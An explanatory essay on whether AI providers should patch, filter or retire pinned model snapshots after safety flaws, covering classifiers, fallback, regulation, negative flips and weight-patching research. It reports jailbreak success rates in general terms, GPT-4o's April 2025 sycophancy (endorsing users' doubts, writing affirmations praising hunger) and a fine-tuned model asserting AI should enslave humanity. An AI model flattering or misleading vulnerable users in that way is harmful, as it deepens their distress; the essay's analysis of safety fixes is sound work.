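# Frozen model versions and safety fixes: whether AI providers should change, filter or retire a model that customers have pinned

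## What a pinned model is and where a safety fix can be made

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sell access to them in two ways. The public uses an app, while businesses write software that sends requests to a model and receives its answers through an interface called an API. With API access, the company running the model is the provider and the business using it is the customer.

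A model's responses depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Further training changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A customer that has spent months testing its software against one model does not want that behaviour to change, so providers sell snapshots, each a fixed set of weights with its own name. A customer that writes a snapshot's name into its software has pinned that model, and the software keeps using it until the customer chooses to switch or the provider shuts the snapshot down.

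Pinning becomes a problem when someone finds that a snapshot is unsafe. Often the finding is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A model can also do harm in an ordinary conversation, for example by flattering a distressed user and agreeing that his family is plotting against him.

Suppose an insurer has built a tool that reads claim files, checks them against the policy and drafts a decision for a human handler. Its staff ran the tool on several thousand old claims using one snapshot of a model, compared the drafts with the handlers' decisions, reworded their instructions until the error rate was tolerable, and pinned the snapshot. Eight months later, a security researcher reports a jailbreak, a way of framing a request that gets that snapshot to write working malware. The insurer has never asked the model for malware. The provider must now decide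 what to do about a model that the insurer and every other customer who pinned it expect to stay the same.

### One request, part by part

The insurer's software sends a request containing the snapshot's name, the insurer's instructions and the text of a claim. The provider may add its own instructions before the weights process any of this. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first version (OpenAI, 2024) listed a "platform" role for "messages added by OpenAI", alongside the developer and user roles, and used the roles to decide which instruction takes priority in a conflict. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* places the hard rules at a "root" or "system" level, where neither customers nor users can override them.

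The contents of the added messages are harder to find out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave GPT-5 an instruction through the API and then got it to describe others, about the length of its answers, that he had not written. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since models make things up. A February 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, offers stronger evidence. A developer there describes telling four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. The snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 answered 12 February and cited a system message. Weights fixed in August 2025 cannot track the date, so something outside them almost certainly supplied it, and presumably updates it daily. Another poster copied out a longer message, which included a line against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but we have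 only the poster's word for that text. If it is accurate, OpenAI was trying to reduce flattery with a written instruction, which it could do without changing the weights.

A filter is a separate system, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that inspects requests or answers and can block them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends that customer's access to the model. OpenAI recommends that customers attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the others. An insurer that lets claimants type into its tool and skips this step could lose access to the model because of one claimant's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes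 a similar system for models that the company rates as a serious cybersecurity risk. The company says it is still calibrating this system, which may flag legitimate defensive work.

If the request gets through, the model's weights turn the text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling step picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The weights also provide some of the model's safety, because training has taught the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these refusals from a classifier's. The model's own refusal reaches the customer's software as ordinary text, which a program can't easily tell from any other answer, while a classifier's refusal carries a marker that a program can read.

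The output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it. On Anthropic's models since Claude 4, a classifier can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells customers to discard the fragment. OpenAI can instead hold an answer back while it runs extra checks, so the insurer's handler sees a pause and then either a complete letter or nothing.

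After a block, the provider can route the request to a different model, which is called fallback. On Anthropic's API, customers opt in to fallback and can either name up to three substitute models or leave the choice to Anthropic, whose recommendations change over time. The response includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation normally go to the substitute without running the pinned model.

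When a customer buys the model through a cloud company, its requests may pass through one more filter. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a Google classifier, separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models, that checks requests with images for child sexual abuse material.

### What the snapshot's name fixes

The name covers at most one of these parts, the weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and that an updated version gets a new name. It says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change, and that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. By Anthropic's own estimate, the resulting differences are occasional and minor.

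Changes under a pinned model name have not always been minor. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one fault at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reported that the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after Anthropic changed how it spread traffic between machines. The other two faults, a badly configured server and a compiler bug, corrupted the step that generates tokens. The compiler bug affected an older model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. These faults were accidents, not attempts to make the models safer, but they show that answers can get noticeably worse under a pinned name without any retraining.

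Providers change their safety filters deliberately. The snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 came with classifiers that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* said the company was still refining them. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to change its enforcement criteria as usage evolves or new models come out. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, argues that a customer depends on the weights, the tooling around them and the safety policy, but has a stability promise for only one of them. The post gives no sources for its examples of failures, but its division of the system agrees with Anthropic's.

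In 2023, OpenAI's blog told customers that for a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Read literally, that rules out a new filter as well as new weights. OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders gave a narrower assurance in June 2025, when customers suspected that the company had cut the price of o3 by quietly switching to a cheaper version. He replied that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name. A footnote to his reply, also quoted by Willison (2025), made an explicit exception for the name chatgpt-4o-latest.

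That exception is close to an alias, a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. In October 2025 Anthropic said that it typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in production software. The two kinds of name are easy to confuse. For Anthropic's older models, only the snapshot name includes a date, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation on, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for gpt-5.6 goes to gpt-5.6-sol. If the insurer had used an alias, it would have agreed in advance to some of the changes that pinning is meant to prevent.

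### From active to retired

No snapshot stays on sale forever. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines four states:

- Active: Anthropic fully supports the model and recommends it.
- Legacy: the model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later.
- Deprecated: the model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommended a replacement.
- Retired: requests to the model fail.

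The legacy state is a little odd given the promise that a snapshot's weights never change, and no model in Anthropic's status table was in that state in late November 2026. Sonnet 4.5 shows the usual course. Its snapshot dates from 29 September 2025, and Anthropic deprecated it on 30 September 2026 and set its retirement for 30 November 2026. The company says it retires models to make room for new ones, so a retirement doesn't imply that anyone found a fault. It has also committed to keeping the weights of retired models.

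Other companies divide a model's life into different stages. OpenAI has three (active, deprecated and shutdown). Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, also has three, which AWS's *Model lifecycle* calls active, legacy and end-of-life. Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Anthropic's models, so the insurer's snapshot could be gone from Anthropic's API but still available on Bedrock, which matters if Anthropic removed it because of a jailbreak.

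### The provider's four choices

The provider in the insurer's case can leave the snapshot alone, patch its weights, put a filter around it, or withdraw it. It can also combine these measures, for example by adding a filter this week and withdrawing the snapshot next month. It can take these steps only with models it runs itself, not with weights that others have downloaded.

If the provider leaves the snapshot alone, the insurer's tool keeps drafting the same sort of letters and would still pass the same tests. The jailbreak also keeps working for anyone with access to the snapshot, which may include people outside the company if the tool passes claimants' text to the model. The provider may well fix the weakness in its next snapshot, but that helps the insurer only when it switches to it.

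A weight patch means training the snapshot further, or editing its weights directly, to remove a particular weakness. If the provider releases the patched version under a new name, the old version keeps its flaw and the insurer keeps using it. Patching a model under the same name is contested, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not do it. The insurer's software would not notice such a patch, because requests would still succeed and responses would carry the same name. But the model uses the same weights to refuse malware requests and to read claim files, so some drafts could come out differently. A burst-pipe claim that the old version rightly accepted might now be rejected, which engineers call a negative flip. The insurer would learn of it by running its old claims through the tool again, or from an angry policyholder.

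A filter leaves the weights unchanged and lets most claims through as before, but it can produce false positives, blocking harmless claims that resemble what it is meant to block. An insurer that sells cover against hacking will sooner or later feed its tool a forensic report on a ransomware attack, which will discuss exploits and malicious code, and Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger its "cyber" category. The insurer might not notice the refusal at once, because Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as a successful response with a marker in it. Monitoring that only counts errors will miss it, and batch results list refused requests as succeeded. If the insurer has switched on fallback, another model drafts the claim instead, and the insurer will never have checked that model unless it chose and tested it beforehand.

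The provider could also reword the instructions it adds to each request. This is quick and doesn't change the weights, and it may be the obvious thing to try for a problem like flattery. But the new instructions go in with every request, including those unrelated to the problem, whereas a filter affects only what it blocks.

Withdrawal means removing the snapshot from service at short notice because of a safety problem, either for good or until the provider has a fix. An ordinary retirement at Anthropic comes with at least 60 days' notice. The insurer will notice a withdrawal because its requests start to fail. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model returns a 404 error, the code a web browser gets for a missing page. The insurer can't use the claims tool until it names another model, and somebody has to rerun the several thousand old claims on that model before the handlers can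 rely on its drafts.

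## The case for leaving a pinned model exactly as it is

Customers who want a pinned model left alone mostly argue from testing. The insurer's tests show how its claims tool will behave next month only if the tool still runs on the model the insurer tested. Suppose that in a final run on 3,000 old claims, no draft disclosed another person's medical details. If new claims resemble the old ones, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true disclosure rate is below about one in a thousand, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one disclosure in 3,000 tries. Now suppose the provider retrains the snapshot to stop it writing malware but keeps its name. The insurer's figure then describes a model that no longer runs. The new model may disclose medical details just as rarely, but the insurer has no evidence either way, and if the provider didn't announce the change, the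 insurer doesn't know that it needs new evidence.

Leaving a pinned model unchanged matters for safety as well as convenience, because customers run their own safety tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that they keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model version, their prompts or their document collection changes, to check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias. If the provider patched the model without changing its version name, the patch would not trigger these tests.

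*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning because a customer that controls when an update arrives can test it on arrival, whereas one that doesn't may learn of a fault from its users' complaints. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls unannounced changes a governance risk because a silent update can alter a model's behaviour permanently, while a dip in performance is temporary. It suggests treating the model like any other bought-in software component. The customer writes down what the model must do, such as produce valid data files or write login code that passes security tests, and an automatic check blocks any new version that fails these requirements until someone has reviewed it. This check can't protect the customer if the provider swaps the weights behind an existing name, because the new version is then in production before the customer can test it.

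*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple measure of how much an update has changed:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a human. *D* is the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome. If 60 of the insurer's 3,000 claims move from "draft an acceptance" to "refer to a handler", *D* is 0.02. *RADE* doesn't treat this as a failure, since the new outcomes may be better, but somebody should read those 60 claims. *D* doesn't count a letter that still accepts the claim but now states the wrong amount, so the insurer has to check the contents separately.

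*RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as on the fixed set. For the fixed set, the insurer can compare the new version's results with those it saved from the old one. For fresh cases, it needs to run both versions, which it can't do if the provider has replaced the old one with a patch under the same name.

The testing argument is slightly overstated. Providers already change the filters, added instructions and servers around a pinned model, so the insurer never gets exactly the system it tested, and it should be monitoring its results anyway. Pinning the weights still matters because they produce every draft, and researchers have measured differences between successive snapshots of the same model.

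### What US regulators ask for

Customers in regulated industries can also argue that changing a model creates legal work for them. The amount of work depends on the industry, and US rules require less than one might expect.

Medical devices come closest to what these customers describe. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly modifies a device already on the market. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* presents the predetermined change control plan as a way to avoid repeating that process for every change to an AI device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it expects to make, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews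 the plan along with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without applying again, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

The current edition of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. It also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it includes a flowchart for deciding this.

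A medical device's software might send patient data to a pinned language model and show a doctor the answer. A surprise patch from the provider would fit badly with the FDA's rules, because the manufacturer could not have described the change in its plan or validated it before the patched model's answers reached doctors. Whether the manufacturer would then need to make a new submission to the FDA would depend on how much the device's behaviour had changed, which it would have to find out afterwards. The FDA deliberately lets AI devices change after approval, so its rules don't support the idea that a model must stay frozen, only that the company responsible for the device should describe and test a change first.

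Banks have a weaker case than they had a year ago. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced guidance on models that dated from 2011. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI, the category that includes language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". For the models it does cover, the guidance resembles the insurer's argument. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, and how often it does so again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. This applies even to models bought from vendors that won't share the code or data. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers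 were left to work out controls for AI by themselves.

One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, returned to the subject in November. OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence in general, and describes the framework as more applicable to generative AI. The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the wording is permissive, since after a material change a bank "may document" what its system is meant to do. However, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists vendors' model changes among the risks that examiners may look at, and notes that a bank stays accountable for an AI tool even when another company hosts it.

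A bank can fairly tell its provider that it is responsible for the tool's mistakes, including those caused by a change it wasn't told about, but it overstates its case if it says its regulator forbids the provider from changing the model. Law firms advise banks to handle this by contract. Greenberg Traurig suggests that banks review their agreements for notice of changes and a way to exit, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that vendors may change their underlying models while the bank's contractual protections stay the same.

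The April guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it limits the use or watches the results more closely. A provider might cite this passage in reply, and an urgent safety fix seems a reasonable candidate for the same treatment, but the guidance leaves that decision to the bank, not its vendor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

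Another argument for freezing a model is safety. If a researcher reports that a certain jailbreak works on a snapshot, others can check the claim only on the same weights. Engineers also need the old version to test whether the next one is safer. And if the next one turns out worse, the provider can return to the old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

ChatGPT was then running on what Willison (2025) describes as a custom version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates a model by training it on examples of good answers, then having it write its own answers and scoring them with several reward signals, which represent things like correctness, safety and whether users like the result. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

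The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

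According to OpenAI, the updated model not only complimented users but also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations praising hunger, and it wrote them.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the users being flattered were not malicious. A small number of people also tried the update in a live trial and seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

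The human testers came closest to catching the model's sycophancy. Some said the model felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI chose the good metrics over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions it adds to each conversation, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old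 version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

The insurer's worry is that OpenAI knew this model better than any customer could and ran more tests than most customers could afford, yet still released a change that proved harmful within a weekend of ordinary use. A provider in that position can't credibly promise that a patch will leave thousands of customers' software undisturbed. A narrow patch against one jailbreak might have smaller side effects than this broad change to the model's personality, but each part of the April update had also looked harmless before OpenAI combined them.

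The update went to ChatGPT, where users couldn't choose a dated version. Pinning is largely meant to protect customers from such changes, so a business that had pinned a GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have been unaffected.

OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the previous weights in working order. This is a reason to store the original model, but a provider can do that and still patch the version it sells. Outside researchers, however, need the original to stay in service, and they lose it when a provider retires the model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

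### People who never agreed to the risk

The obvious objection is that the insurer gets the stability while other people bear much of the risk. If someone uses the jailbreak to write malware that locks up a hospital's records, the hospital will have had no say in whether the snapshot stayed on sale. A provider that keeps a flawed model unchanged for its careful customers normally keeps it unchanged for everyone, so the attacker doesn't need to get into the insurer's tool. He can open his own account and request the same snapshot by name.

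Supporters of freezing can reply that the fix belongs in the next version. The provider trains a new snapshot without the weakness, releases it under a new name and tells customers what was wrong with the old one. The insurer runs its old claims through both versions, reads the drafts that changed, adjusts its instructions and switches. This protects other people a few weeks or months later than an immediate patch would, but it doesn't break anything in the meantime.

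I think this reply works when the safety fix can wait and customers do move to the safer version. The second condition is less certain than it seems, because the gate in *Test Before You Deploy* holds back any version that fails the customer's tests. If the safer snapshot formats dates in a way that the insurer's software can't read, the insurer stays on the jailbreakable one until somebody finds time to fix the date problem. That is sensible for the insurer, but the people put at risk by the delay can't make the insurer compensate them.

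The provider therefore has to set a date after which the old snapshot stops working, so it would be leaving the model exactly as it is only temporarily. The jailbreak would keep working until then. The provider could reduce the risk by closing the old snapshot to new accounts, which would keep out attackers who arrived after the jailbreak became public, but not those who were already customers.

A provider and a customer could borrow from the FDA's change plans and agree in advance on the kinds of safety fix that the provider may make to a pinned model, how it will test them and how much warning it will give. Any other change would wait for the next version. The insurer would at least know what kinds of fix to expect, but it would still have to rerun its claims after each one. The GPT-4o update also shows how much a provider's own tests can miss.

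The April 2025 rollback doesn't offer a way around this. OpenAI had no reason to keep the flattering version running while users evaluated its replacement, because the replacement was the model they had been using the week before. A jailbreak in an eight-month-old snapshot is usually different. The weakness has probably been in the weights since the snapshot was released, so the provider has no earlier, safer version of it to restore, and the insurer will never have tested the patched model.

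## The case for changing the weights behind the same name

Software companies faced this problem long before language models existed. When someone finds a security hole in a web browser, the browser's maker writes a fix and usually installs it on everyone's computer without waiting to be asked. If customers have to install a fix themselves, many never do, because the person who looks after their server is busy, has left, or worries that the fix will break something else.

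AI customers can be just as slow. Anthropic tells them to move off a deprecated model as soon as possible, and it lets them export their usage by model to find software that still calls the old one. A company that needs this export to learn which models it runs is unlikely to adopt a safer snapshot within a week. If the provider patches the weights behind the existing name, every customer gets the fix on the same day. Patching is also easier for an AI provider than for a browser maker, because the model runs on the provider's own servers.

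The argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software holes, because someone who wants a model to write malware has a reason to avoid the patch. The owner of an unpatched server is usually among the victims of an attack, so he has a reason to install the fix.

Customers can also benefit from a change they didn't ask for. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond over 20 turns to a simulated user who is sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. In August 2025, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or feeding the delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. By October the ratio had reversed. An older model, chatgpt-4o-latest, had about the same results on both dates, so the test probably hadn't changed.

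The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whatever ChatGPT is running, so OpenAI broke no promise. The improvement may have come from new instructions rather than new weights, but either way, a business using that alias got a much safer model without doing anything. Kirgis and colleagues still see a problem in such changes, because a safety test of the August model was almost no help in predicting how safe the October one would be.

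### How a provider makes a weight patch

To fix the malware jailbreak, engineers would first collect requests that succeed against the snapshot, write variations on them, and pair each bad answer with a good one, such as a refusal. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, took their good answers from a second, safer model. They discarded pairs in which both answers were about equally harmful or the "good" answer was unsafe, because the model might otherwise have learned to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers.

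They then trained the patch in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the good answers token by token. The second stage, preference training, uses both answers to each request and tries to increase this quantity:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_{new}(y_{safe}\mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y_{safe}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{new}(y_{unsafe}\mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y_{unsafe}\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the request, and each π is the probability that the old or new version gives a particular answer. If the patch doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the malware, *r* is log 4, about 1.4. Arif and colleagues found that they needed both stages, because the first alone produced fluent answers that were only a little safer, and the second alone made the model safer but its writing worse.

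The provider also has to choose what to train. Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute. A method called LoRA takes less, because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Arif and colleagues also tried training only a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that the model processes before each request. On Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, LoRA cut toxicity by 73% by training 40 million numbers, while the prefix cut it by 69% with 0.2 million.

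A prefix like this is a borderline case. The provider could attach one to an old snapshot and truthfully say that the weights hadn't changed, even though the customer would get different answers. Anthropic's promise covers a model's "configuration" as well as its weights, so the promise presumably rules this out.

Engineers can also edit the weights directly, without any training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a method for open models that may have lost their refusals during fine-tuning for another purpose. In one version, the engineer records the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly separates the two kinds of prompt. The engineer uses it to make a small, simple change to the weights, and can reuse the same patch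 on other models fine-tuned from the same original. The patch restores refusals that the original model had, but closing a jailbreak that already worked on the original may be harder.

The last step is to test the patched model. Arif and colleagues sent 320 harmful requests to their patched models, which resisted them about as well as the safer models they had learned from. The patched models also did about as well against attacks that adapt to the model's answers. In a separate check, patching two models against toxicity barely changed their scores on a general knowledge test.

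This is good evidence that a narrow patch can work. But the models were small, and those in the harmful-request test complied very often before the patch, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The insurer also can't learn from a general knowledge test whether its claims tool still works.

### Why a narrow patch changes other answers

The quantity *r* compares probabilities only on the requests in the training set. If the set contains malware requests but no burst-pipe claims, nothing in the training prevents the burst-pipe answers from changing.

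Needless refusals are the most predictable side effect. Training makes the model more likely to refuse requests that look like those in the failure set, and a forensic report on a ransomware attack looks a lot like them. The provider can reduce the problem by adding harmless security questions and the old version's answers to the training data. But it can do this only for uses it thinks of, and it may never have seen the insurer's claim files.

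Fine-tuning can have much stranger effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several cases, including a model that began asserting that AI should enslave humanity after Betley and colleagues trained it to write insecure code. Kaplan also fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more willing to comply with dangerous requests and to seek resources for themselves. Correct advice had a far smaller effect, which is mildly reassuring because a safety patch trains a model on good answers.

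Kaplan's results are more worrying for the testing step. The shift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it. One of the two models could reason step by step, and with reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A customer that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore see side effects that a provider would miss if it tested only with reasoning on. Kaplan didn't test safety patches or provider updates, so the results don't show that patches do this kind of damage, but they are a reason to test both settings.

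Later patches can also undo earlier ones. On one set of difficult prompts, Arif and colleagues cut the toxic rate, a measure of how often the model produced toxic text, from 100% to 43%. They then trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, and the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though the second round of training included examples from the first patch. When they trained the two patches separately and averaged them, the toxic rate went back to 100%.

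### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of two versions of a commercial model. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts, and shows how much can change when a provider retrains a model and it becomes harder to jailbreak. These models are long out of date, and the comparison doesn't show OpenAI changing a pinned model, because each snapshot had its own name.

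Chen and colleagues took 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly and combined each with a popular jailbreak. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. Without the jailbreak, the rate fell from 21% to 5%.

Ordinary behaviour changed as well. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of multiple-choice opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. In one example, the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. In another test, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March version did so 99.5% of the time, but the June version did so only 0.5% of the time because it kept capitalising the answer. A person would hardly notice the capital letter, but it would break a program that looks for a lower-case "yes".

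In the coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% of the March ones. The June version wrote better code, but a customer that fed its answers straight into another program would have seen far more failures.

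The result that got the most attention, on prime numbers, was also the weakest. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would get a perfect score. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that OpenAI had changed GPT-4's behaviour without making it less capable. They also objected that the coding test checked whether an answer ran as delivered, not whether the code was correct.

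The paper now includes 500 composite numbers and the coding results with the extra text removed. On the mixed set of numbers, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. The critics left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so half would have been even and easy to spot.

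The insurer's tool would fail whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or merely stopped using it, and the critics accept this. The study can't show that safety training caused the other changes, because the June update may have combined many kinds of training. A patch aimed at a single jailbreak should affect other behavior less, but nobody has published a comparable before-and-after test of such a patch on a commercial model.

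### Counting the answers that break

A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the insurer tests a patched model on 1,000 claims. The old version got 900 right and the patched one gets 910, so accuracy has gone up by one percentage point. The individual results might look like this:

| | Patched version right | Patched version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
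| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The 40 claims in the top right are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,old} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\,new} \neq y_i\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *y* is the right answer, and hats mark the two versions' answers. The bracket equals 1 when the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. In this example the rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If the same rate held across all 3,000 of the insurer's old claims, the patch would have turned 120 right answers into wrong ones.

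*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. Of the patched model's 90 errors, 40 are new, so the share is 44%. These 40 may do more harm than the 50 old ones because they turn up in claims that the insurer's handlers had come to trust, whereas the handlers have learned where the old version goes wrong and check those claims carefully.

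Some answers change even without an update, because models generate text partly at random. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion questions, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7% for the June version. The insurer should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often its answers differ before it attributes any changes to a patch.

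Engineers can reduce negative flips by using the old model as a teacher for the new one. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, describes training a small add-on for an updated model. Training pulls the add-on towards the old model when it gets the next token wrong, and keeps it close to the new model otherwise. This removed up to 40% of negative flips, with the best result in an upgrade from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The paper also argues that when the new model can't correct one of the old model's mistakes, it should make the same mistake, because users have learned to work around it.

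In the insurer's case, a 40% reduction would leave 24 broken claims instead of 40. But Echterhoff and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each task, using examples with known right answers. For the claims tool, those examples are the insurer's confidential files. They also tested the method on upgrades to whole models, so its effect on a narrow safety patch is unknown.

An update can make a model less safe in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flips" for cases where an updated model loses resistance to attack. Something similar happened with GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023. The share of sensitive questions it answered under the jailbreak fell from 100% to 96%, but when Chen and colleagues asked the same questions plainly, the share it answered rose from 2% to 8%. A provider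 that tests a patch only against the jailbreak it was meant to fix could miss a new weakness elsewhere.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's documentation rules out changing the weights behind an existing model name, and OpenAI has publicly said much the same about pinned models. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and noted in its changelog that "Model and model weights are unchanged". These are statements to developers, so a customer that wants to rely on them should check whether its contract says the same.

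The following month, OpenAI updated the image encoder for GPT-5.4 to fix a small bug and kept the model's name. This is the closest thing to an exception that it has announced. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process, and it usually has learned weights of its own. OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed those weights or only the code around them. It told customers that some uses might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. An insurer that sends in photographs of water damage might still have wanted to rerun its tests.

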